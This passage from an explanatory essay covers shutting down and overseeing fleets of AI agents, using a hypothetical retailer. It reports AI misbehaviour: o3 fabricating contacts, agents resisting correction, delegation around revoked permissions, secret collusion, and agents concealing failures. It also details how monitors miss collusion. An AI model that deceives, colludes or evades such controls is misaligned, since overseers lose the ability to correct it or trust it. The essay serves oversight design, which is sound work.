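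Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. Ending an agent's own program may not be enough. The agency also recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the servers that run their model.

An agent needs its model at every turn of the loop, so it can't choose a new action if it can't reach the model. If all 500 agents connect through the same gateway, the retailer can block them all with one rule, including any that nobody listed. Each harness may still carry out an action the model has already requested. If every agent has one such action waiting, the group takes at most 500 more actions, compared with up to 2,500 under a five-minute lease.

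Programs that the agents have started keep running without the model. For example, a worker may have written a program that checks a supplier's price every ten minutes and orders when it falls below a threshold. Restricting the network would block those orders, which is a good reason to use both measures. The harness also has to carry out any closing steps on its own, since it can no longer use the model to find out which orders are half finished.

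How easily the retailer can cut the connection depends on how it built the system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises organisations to separate the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the model servers where possible. Separation gives the retailer a specific connection to block. Turner describes the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the strictest of which allows no external network access and hosts the model locally. This isolates the agents well, but blocking the company's internet connection wouldn't stop them, because their model is inside the isolated environment. The retailer would need a separate switch there.

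Cutting a shared connection can also stop services that should keep running. If the retailer's customer service assistant calls the model through the same account, closing that account takes the assistant offline too. The NCSC recommends a unique identity for each agent, which would let the gateway block one team and leave the rest connected. It also recommends that credentials last for the shortest practical time. A login that expires after ten minutes works much like a lease, but it limits access only to the service that issued it.

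### Why removing one agent may change little

Suppose the director terminates the worker that began the run on fans. The orchestrator's plan still includes buying fans for that warehouse, so the team agent detects that the job is not done and assigns another worker. The replacement runs on the same model, reads the same stock file and receives the same instruction, so it may well place the same order. To prevent this, the director has to cancel the job in the plan as well as stop the worker.

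Shared files can also preserve an agent's influence after it has been removed. In the AI Village case, removing o3 during the search would have left in place the file that made its invented contact list look real. Reid and colleagues think this file and the agents' persistent memories together made the agents resist correction. One of them, Claude Opus, tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. The Village's operator eventually banned o3 after it had spread invented information for months. Reid and colleagues regard the ban as a real remedy, but say it came after the damage.

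They suggest labeling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. If the retailer did this, the director could find every entry a stopped worker had made in the stock file and check it before other agents used it. She would still have to look for copies in the other agents' memories.

Taking a permission away from one agent may not be enough either if other agents still have it. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that carries out another agent's request without checking whether that agent was entitled to make it. Language models are prone to this because they generally treat incoming instructions as legitimate. If the director removes one worker's right to place orders, the worker may pass its order, as part of the job, to another worker that still has that right. The remedy is to check before every sensitive action whether the person at the top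 of the delegation tree has authorised it. The check must use the current permissions, since the director may have changed them after the task began.

### Why stopping half a group can leave inconsistent work

Stopping only some of the agents can cause errors that would not have occurred if all of them had stopped or all had kept running. Suppose the retailer is moving 200 fans from its Leeds warehouse to Bristol. One worker subtracts 200 from the Leeds figure in the stock file, but the director stops a second worker just before it adds 200 to the Bristol figure. The fans are on a lorry, but the file no longer includes them. A third worker, still running, sees that Bristol is short of fans and orders 200 more.

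If the director had stopped the whole system, the file would still have been wrong, but no agent would have acted on it before someone could correct it. The second worker would have completed the entry if she had stopped nobody. A partial stop is safest when the agents sharing a task are either all stopped or all left running. Here, the director could have let both workers finish the transfer, or stopped both and reversed the first entry.

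A stopped agent can also block others. Programs often lock a file while changing it so that no other program writes to it at the same time. If the director terminates a worker that has locked the stock file, the other teams may have to wait until somebody removes the lock. Locks that expire automatically avoid this, but the half-finished change may then become visible to every agent.

Reid and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints during long tasks, so that the organisation can restore the agents to the last state known to be good. In a group, the checkpoints have to match. If the retailer restores one worker to 2:00 pm and its partner to 2:30, the partner may have a record of a message that the first worker has not yet sent. The retailer therefore needs to save related agents and their shared files together, or keep a record of the messages between them so that it can reconstruct a consistent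 state.

### Checking from outside that the agents have stopped

An agent's own report that it has stopped is weak evidence. A message from its harness is stronger evidence, but covers only the agents that the harness manages. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard could suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The retailer should look for evidence in systems that the agents don't control.

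The operating system or cloud provider can show which programs are still running. The model servers' records show whether any agent is still requesting output, and network records show whether anything is still contacting suppliers. Suppliers and the bank can confirm when the last order or payment arrived. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to keep logs of network traffic and access alongside the agents' own transcripts, and to make them tamper-proof where possible. The agency also encourages organisations to label outgoing communications so outsiders can tell that an autonomous agent sent them. If the retailer's labels also identified the agent, the fan supplier could say which worker had placed an order, even though the workers share an account.

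A period without activity is useful evidence that every agent has stopped, but only if it is long enough. The full system takes about 500 actions a minute, so a silent minute means that most of the agents have stopped, but one could easily still be running. If one remaining worker acts at random moments, once a minute on average, the chance that it does nothing for a whole minute is about 37 percent. The chance that it does nothing for five minutes is below 1 percent. Even a wait of several minutes would not reveal a worker scheduled to place its next order at eight the following morning.

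The retailer therefore also has to test whether the agents could still act. Staff can check that the supplier rejects a stopped agent's credentials, or that the gateway refuses a harmless test call. They should also look for timers and scheduled orders.

### What a stand-down drill tests

Organisations can use a stand-down drill to check that a stop works before an emergency. An opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire defines the drill as a test of whether an agent that has been told to stop can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. It argues that organisations should give agents no access until they pass, and must run the drill while the agents are working as a team. A drill on one agent couldn't reveal a broken link in the delegation tree or another agent taking over the cancelled job.

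The retailer could run its 500 agents in a copy of the purchasing system with simulated suppliers, give the order to stop at a moment that the people operating the controls don't know in advance, and measure four things:

- how long it takes until the last action ends
- how many actions the agents start after the order
- how many running agents were missing from the list
- how many orders, payments and file entries remain half finished

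It should then repeat the drill with faults. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing problems such as unavailable sub-agents, delayed responses and malformed messages, and measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. For a shutdown, the obvious tests are to crash the orchestrator before giving the order, to disconnect the renewal service, and to have a team agent start 20 workers while the stop is under way. A system that stops in ten seconds when everything works may take five minutes when the orchestrator has crashed, because the workers then stop only when their leases expire.

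The drill should continue through the restart. Gulf News recommends that staff check unfinished transactions, correct the records and look for scheduled work that is still active before restarting anything. In the retailer's case, staff should also clear the faulty instruction from the plan and the shared files before they issue new leases. Otherwise the restarted workers will read it and order the fans again. If staff restart one team first and keep the others frozen, any leftover instruction would show up while only about 55 agents could act on it.

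## When should a halt be automatic and when should a person decide?

Even a stop command that reaches all 500 agents in ten seconds comes too late if the purchasing director takes an hour to give it. Software can give the command within a second of an alarm, but most alarms are false, and acting on a false one may halt useful work. Whether the retailer should let software act alone depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how much harm the agents can do while a person investigates, and how much damage an unnecessary halt would do.

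### What an alarm can respond to

Some alarms respond to a single action. For example, the tool gateway can detect that a worker has called a forbidden tool, or has downloaded 40,000 customer records when it normally reads about 20. The forbidden call breaks a rule, although the cause may be an outdated permissions list. The download is more ambiguous because the worker may have a legitimate reason for it.

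Other alarms compare many agents. Workers who normally message only their team agent may start writing to another team, 40 workers may place similar orders within minutes, or the number of running agents may double in an hour. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for controlling large markets of agents, suggests several such signals, including a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, and agents creating new tools or new agents faster than before.

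The $8,000 fan orders would trigger only the second kind of alarm, and only if one monitor received the records of all 40 workers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a company with 45 customer service agents in three groups of 15. A separate team monitors each group with its own software, so nobody can detect a pattern across all three groups.

A fall in normal activity can also be a warning. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), language models played Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players can challenge one another's claims. After some players adopted a secret tool for colluding, their challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 percent, while their bluffing rate rose only from 43.9 to 51.4 percent. If some of the retailer's agents check invoices that others submit, a sudden drop in rejections deserves attention.

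*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, examines agents' actions as well as their messages. It uses regret, a measure of how far the agents' choices fall short of the best available result for the whole group. Calculating regret requires knowing that best result, which is easier in a test than in real use, such as in a purchasing department.

### How well monitors detect misbehaviour in a group

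*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested how early a monitor can detect secret cooperation. Committees of three to eight agents, all running on the language model Qwen3-14B, discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for one of two options. In 1,000 runs, the researchers secretly instructed some agents to push the option the evidence did not support. Another 1,900 runs contained no collusion, although many had features that resembled it.

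The table shows the share of the 1,000 attempts that each monitor detected before the vote, while someone could still have stopped the attempt. Each monitor's threshold produced false alarms in 1 percent of the runs without collusion.

| Monitor | What it examines | Attempts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | Public messages | 20% |
| Language model trained for the task | Public messages | 18% |
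| Two general language models as judges | Public messages | 10% and 25% |
| Probe trained by an earlier published method | The model's internal activity | 6% |
| Probe also trained on agents that resemble colluders | The model's internal activity | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | The model's internal activity | 45% |

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it produces text. The probe behind the 86 percent result mostly detected the instruction to collude rather than the decision to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman included agents that received the same instruction with a note saying they had declined. They then removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model read and scored the same public messages again. The probe's score for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0.5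 is guessing. The score fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, on a code review task and with two larger models.

For the last probe in the table, the researchers gave every agent the same instruction and let each one choose whether to collude. The probe therefore could not rely on detecting the instruction. It is the better guide to how well a monitor could detect an actual decision to collude, and it missed more than half of the attempts.

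Monitors that read only messages can also miss collusion, because in 57 percent of the attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Probes avoid this problem, but they require access to the model's internals, which the retailer usually won't have if it rents the model from a provider.

An earlier benchmark gave more encouraging results. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions and applied them to card counting in blackjack, where agents passed signals through their public remarks. On each of four models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00. However, the colluders in both settings had been told to collude. The probes worked only partly in environments where agents colluded without instructions. In one of these, the agents put their coordination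 into words in only 2 of 229 colluding runs.

Ordinary errors are hard to detect too. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 methods for finding the steps that went wrong when groups of agents worked on escape-room puzzles. The methods depended heavily on labelled examples of errors, and their performance varied with the model the agents used. Errors that set off further errors were among the hardest to find, although an early halt would be most useful for these. Checking only the final result would miss 8 to 30 percent of the errors, depending on the model, because they occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve. *CASPIAN* (2026) addresses cascades by tracking how influence spreads through messages, shared memory and tools together.

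A monitor can also compare the group with its own past. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts the control chart, a tool from factory quality control that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. The software asks the agents the same questions at intervals and reduces the changes in their answers to one number for the group.

In a test with five agents, a normal range fixed at the start produced repeated false alarms because the agents were legitimately learning new facts. Recalculating the range from the latest 200 observations stopped the false alarms, but the range also adjusted to an agent whose answers gradually became false. Helm and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100,000 simulated agents, using a simple program in place of a language model. In one setting, 100 faulty agents spread a planted phrase to the memories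 of 57 percent of the others without any rise in alarms.

Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off between tolerating change and detecting slow harm, but they have proved this only for their own charts, under simplifying assumptions. The retailer can partly avoid the trade-off by keeping fixed limits on quantities that have no reason to drift, such as the number of agents or a team's daily spending. The chart doesn't show which agent is responsible, so an automatic halt based on it would have to stop a large part of the group.

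### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 3 of the 30,000 actions the retailer's agents take in an hour are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In an average hour it produces:

- true alarms: 3 × 0.95 = 2.85
- false alarms: 29,997 × 0.01 ≈ 300
- share of alarms that are real: 2.85 ÷ 302.85 ≈ 0.9 percent

Only about one alarm in a hundred is for a harmful action, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. If the software stopped a worker at every alarm, it would stop one about every 12 seconds, nearly always over a harmless action. Test results may therefore not hold in daily use. In Ma and colleagues' evaluation of detectors, almost 20 percent of the actions were faulty, compared with 0.01 percent at the retailer, so a far larger share of the same detector's alarms would be correct in the test.

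Even if the detector caught every harmful action, still only 1 percent of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless actions, about 9 percent of its alarms would be real, and at 0.01 percent nearly half would be.

A second check can have a similar effect. Suppose another detector with the same accuracy examines only the flagged actions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. It confirms 2.7 of the harmful actions and 3 of the harmless ones, so 47 percent of the confirmed alarms are real. But if it makes many of the same mistakes and confirms half of the 300 false alarms, less than 2 percent of the confirmed alarms are real. A second detector may therefore help little if it is built on the same language model as the first.

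Several alarms close together are stronger evidence than one. A team of 54 workers takes 540 actions in ten minutes, which should produce about five false alarms. If these occurred independently, the chance of 20 or more would be about one in a million. But false alarms often have a common cause. A heatwave, for example, can lead 40 workers to place unusual but reasonable orders, so a cluster of alarms shows that something has changed, but not that it is harmful.

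Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a test of the whole group has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each minute, and the minutes are independent, the chance of at least one in an hour is 45 percent. Rose and colleagues describe a sequential test that avoids this by accumulating evidence. After each observation, the software calculates how many times more probable everything seen so far would be if the agents were colluding than if they were not. If it raises an alarm only when that ratio reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the test runs. The test usually takes longer to confirm real collusion, and the guarantee holds only if the software has an accurate model of normal behaviour.

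### A rule for halting at once

The director can halt the agents as soon as an alarm sounds, or let them run while somebody investigates. An immediate halt is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the expected cost of halting for nothing:

p × h × t > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, h is the harm per minute, t is the number of minutes a person needs to decide, and C is the harm caused by a false halt.

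Suppose the harm would be $50,000 a minute, about the value of six surplus fan orders, and an investigation takes ten minutes. If p is 0.01, waiting has an expected cost of 0.01 × $50,000 × 10 = $5,000. The software should then halt at once only if a false halt would cost less than $5,000 / 0.99, or about $5,050. If a second check raises p to 0.5, the expected cost of waiting rises to $250,000. A halt that would cost $200,000 if the alarm were false has an expected cost of $100,000, so the software should halt at once.

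The rule relies on several assumptions:

- The halt takes effect immediately and prevents all further harm. If it would prevent only half, the left side of the rule is halved.
- The harm grows steadily. A worker that publishes the whole customer database does nearly all the damage in the first minute, so a halt after the alarm prevents little.
- The person reaches the right answer after t minutes. If the person may dismiss a real alarm, waiting is more dangerous than the rule suggests.
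- The retailer can estimate p. Mohsin and Rahman found that thresholds set to guarantee a certain rate of false alarms no longer did so when the wording of the agents' instructions changed.
- Money is a reasonable measure of both sides, and the retailer could survive the worst outcome. If one real incident could bankrupt it, it should halt sooner than the rule says.

The rule also ignores the useful work that a halt interrupts when the alarm is real. If we count the full cost of the halt whether the alarm is real or false, the condition becomes p × h × t > C. At p = 0.5, a $200,000 halt still meets this condition, but a $300,000 halt meets only the original one.

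The cost of a false halt may also depend on how long the investigation takes. If the agents resume as soon as a person clears the alarm, and each lost minute costs c, then C is c × t. The time appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving p × h > (1 − p) × c. A slow investigation then doesn't by itself justify an automatic halt, because the cost of the halt grows at the same rate as the harm. A slow investigation does favour an automatic halt when most of the cost comes from restarting the agents, since that cost doesn't depend on how long the halt lasts.

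### Matching the response to the evidence

A weak alarm can justify a small intervention even if it can't justify a large one. Rearranging the rule gives C ÷ (C + h × t) as the lowest p at which a measure is worthwhile. The table again uses a harm of $50,000 a minute for ten minutes. The costs are illustrative, and each measure is assumed to prevent all the harm.

| Automatic measure | Cost if the alarm is false | Worthwhile if p is above |
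|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | $20 | 0.004% |
| Pause one worker | $200 | 0.04% |
| Block a team's login to one supplier | $2,000 | 0.4% |
| Stop one team | $20,000 | 3.8% |
| Stop the whole system | $200,000 | 28.6% |

An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real therefore justifies any of the first three measures. The retailer should use the cheapest one that would contain the suspected harm. Pausing one worker is enough if that worker is causing the whole loss. But if 40 workers are each causing one-fortieth of it, pausing one prevents at most $12,500 of harm. At p = 0.01, the expected saving is at most $125, less than the $198 expected cost of a false pause. Blocking the supplier login costs ten times as much as pausing one worker but covers all 40.

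The response can become stronger as evidence accumulates. The software might hold the flagged order, run a second check, and block the login if the check confirms the problem. If similar alarms come from the rest of the team, it can stop the team and refuse requests to start new agents. At each stage the software preserves the records so a person can reconstruct what happened.

Even a cheap measure, such as pausing a worker, would cost $60,000 an hour if it were applied at each of the 300 false alarms. Somebody would also have to review every pause, and people can oversee only so many agents. If reviewers fall behind, t grows. With p at 0.01, an increase in t from ten minutes to an hour raises the highest justified cost of a halt from about $5,050 to about $30,300. The retailer might therefore allow the software to stop more at night, when nobody is available to answer quickly.

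A person is most useful where the rule lacks reliable numbers. The retailer may have no basis for estimating p for a new kind of alarm, or for estimating the harm from a halt that stops a hospital's order for medical supplies. In these cases the software can still hold individual actions while a person decides about anything larger. A person should also normally decide when to restart, because a lack of new alarms during a halt is not evidence that anyone has corrected the fault.

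### What stock markets show about circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Much of this trading is automated, so the exchanges have several decades of experience with stopping many programs at once.

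What happened at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, shows the danger of trading without an effective automatic limit. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On 1 August 2012, old code on the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

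People had a chance to intervene, since the firm's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected it to any control that would stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. By the rule above, if people needed ten minutes to investigate, even a 1 percent chance of such a fault would have justified a halt costing up to $1 million.

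On 24 August 2015, by contrast, US exchanges had too many halts. They pause trading in an individual share or fund for at least five minutes if its price moves outside a set band and does not quickly return. Nearly 1,300 pauses occurred that day, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying the fund and selling the shares, or the reverse. They could not do this reliably while some funds and shares were halted and others weren't, and some funds briefly sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause. The retailer had a similar problem with the transfer of 200 fans from Leeds to Bristol, where stopping one of two workers left the stock file wrong.

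The market-wide breaker worked more smoothly in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. It stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and the index did not go on to reach the 13 percent threshold on any of those days. A working group of the exchanges and other market participants concluded that the breaker had performed as intended. This is limited evidence that the halts calmed the market, because the exchanges were assessing their own mechanism, the index still closed 12 percent lower on 16 March, and the US central bank was taking emergency measures in the same weeks.

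China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 the country introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in its main share index and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening, and when trading resumed after the pause, it took about a minute to reach 7 percent. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

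The Chinese regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being unable to sell later rush to sell as the price approaches the threshold for a halt, and so push the price down further. The explanation fits the last minute of trading on 7 January, when only two percentage points separated the pause from closure for the day. However, investors also had other reasons to sell, because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

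Evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. In a 2003 study of daily price limits on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one. The working group found little sign of the effect in the US halts of March 2020. The danger probably depends on the design and is greatest when a short pause comes just before a much longer closure.

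### From stock exchanges to a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets where AI agents buy services from one another. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform any task that people routinely perform, may first appear in a group of specialised agents rather than in a single model. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this, so they want to control the market through which the agents cooperate.

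The proposal has four layers of protection: the rules of the market, minimum safety requirements for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored gateways. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously. A small charge on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding the market with requests.

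The circuit breakers would respond in stages. A mild response would raise transaction costs or limit how often particular agents can act, while the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Separate capability limits could quarantine agents that take too much computing power or create new agents too quickly. Trusted people could stop any agent and the tasks it had delegated, and some automated systems could do the same where people would be too slow. After a halt, full operation would resume only once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

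Market experience supports several parts of this design. Knight Capital's losses show the value of a limit that takes effect before anyone has diagnosed the problem. The pauses of August 2015 show the danger of halting some agents while others still rely on them, a risk in any response aimed at part of a market. China's circuit breaker suggests that the triggers for mild and severe responses should be set well apart. These cases give reason to expect the proposal to help, but they did not test it, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

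A stock exchange can exactly measure the 7 percent fall that triggers a halt, although it can't tell whether the fall is justified. No single number measures harm in a group of agents, so a circuit breaker has to rely on substitutes such as transaction frequency, which also rises on a busy day. The base-rate problem is therefore likely to be worse for agents than on an exchange.

An exchange also controls every trade made on it. The retailer's agents can contact suppliers by e-mail or through their websites, so a breaker on one channel may leave the others open. The monitored gateways in the proposal would give the operator comparable control but would also restrict the outside contact that makes the agents useful.

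A pause in trading gives people time to reconsider their orders, but agents that resume with the same plan and stock file may repeat theirs. Some agents do work that can't safely wait, so the proposal exempts essential activity. Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as essential, and the exemption would be useless if every operator could claim it.

Exchanges publish their thresholds, but Tomašev and colleagues want to hide some of the trigger conditions from the agents. They expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any limit they know. Hiding a threshold should also weaken a magnet effect, because agents can't rush to act before a limit they don't know. But it makes halts harder to predict for owners whose agents are behaving properly, and agents can learn something about the limit from each halt. The retailer could tell its agents' users what happens during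 a halt and publish the outer limits on spending, while varying the lower thresholds that trigger an investigation.

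## How many agents can people oversee?

Suppose people at the retailer check one action in every hundred before it takes effect. The 500 agents take 30,000 actions an hour, so 300 need review. At two minutes each, the reviews take 600 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy ten people. The other 99 percent of actions take effect without review.

With only eight reviewers, the retailer can clear 240 actions an hour, and the other 60 join a queue. After eight hours, 480 actions are waiting, which is two hours' work for the whole team. The reviewers could avoid the queue by spending 96 seconds on each action instead of 120, and the approval screen would look the same. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more decisions than their reviewers can examine properly. This can happen long before a harmful action gets through, so a lack of incidents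 is poor evidence that the reviews are working.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem before language models existed. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to put it back on course.

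fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the formula gives 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 agents per person. After the person attends to one agent, it works alone for the 20 minutes she needs to attend to the other ten. The retailer would need 46 people to oversee its 500 agents. This is more than the ten reviewers because each agent now needs attention about once every 20 actions rather than once every hundred.

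A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can be left alone for longer but also achieves less, and that a more independent one may need such elaborate instructions that the person saves no time. Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Neglect time is hard to measure for language-model agents because it ends when the agent's work becomes unacceptable, which may be long before the agent asks for help.

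The formula also assumes that the person notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting, either in a queue or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs her:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The table applies this to agents that work alone for 20 minutes and need two minutes of attention. The waiting times are illustrative.

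| Minutes in the queue | Minutes before the person notices | Agents per person | People for 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 46 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.7 | 66 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 167 |

Cummings and Mitchell based their correction on a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, while the operator replanned after unexpected events and sometimes gave the command to fire. Including waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. With highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, capacity still fell by 36 percent. Cummings and Mitchell regard their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

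They also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the retailer needs 15 people instead of ten to review 300 actions an hour. The drones were independent of one another, but the retailer's agents share a stock file. One wrong figure could make 40 of them need attention in the same minute, so the queue would be longest when a delay does the most harm.

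People who supervise language-model agents seem to manage far fewer than 11. In a test of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for coordinating coding agents that work in parallel, participants used an average of 3.25 agents with the tool and 2.31 without it. The short time that agents work between replies helps to explain these small numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* studied millions of interactions, and an online summary of it, jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, reports that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds at a time. If the user needs 30 seconds to read the result and reply, fan-out is only 2.5.

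The same summary puts the longest 0.1 percent of runs at over 45 minutes in January 2026, but many organisations deliberately keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps would give a fan-out of 6 for a worker that takes one action a minute.

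### Why reviewers miss what they are shown

Even when there are enough reviewers, they can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about programming tools, cites a 1999 flight simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people working without an aid missed 3 percent.

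Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering many similar requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

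Fatigue can explain only part of this, since most testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so a purchasing director protecting her own budget might be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check. Suppose the retailer's reviewers did no better than the testers, and the 300 actions were those flagged by the detector with mostly false alarms. In an eight-hour day, ten people would then stop about three harmful actions and approve about 20 others that were also harmful.

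*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied ordinary work, following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, and a higher approval rate doesn't show how many faults got through. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, which suggests that trust isn't the whole explanation.

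Sometimes oversight fails because of the prompt itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reviewer couldn't make a good decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a real control if she receives the wrong evidence or sees it only after the damage.

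Loss of skill takes longer to appear, and fewer studies have measured it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths during colonoscopies. When working without the aid, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. A buyer who hasn't negotiated with a supplier for two years could similarly become worse at recognising bad terms.

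### Does overseeing agents weaken the ability to oversee them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer must know what the agents are doing, understand the task and question what she sees. Relying on agents takes away the practice that maintains these abilities. As the agents improve, she steps in less often, so she is least prepared when a rare and serious failure occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an irony of automation.

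Developers commonly use people's reactions to train and evaluate their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and a developer treats those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These encourage reviewers to look even less closely, which feeds back into training.

The evidence for the first part is fairly good, although much of it comes from tasks other than supervising agents, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The training cycle is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and support it with separate findings, such as that users prefer models that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal failures.

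Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only provides results for users to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that reading explanations takes attention that people are already short of, and that explanations can increase unjustified trust. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this is an assumption about future systems that nobody has yet demonstrated.

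The dispute is largely about whether practice can preserve people's skills without being too burdensome. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI, take breaks, rotate between tasks and record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving some decisions for people. The retailer's buyers could handle one product category themselves each month. This would use up some of the time that the agents save, and users may dislike it.

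Anthropic's usage data suggest that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. jc-aiwiki reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

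The higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. Users who no longer approve each step have to interrupt to correct anything, so the rate would rise even if they were no more attentive. Many interruptions may also happen because users change their minds. People who stay with the product for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

### Choosing what to review

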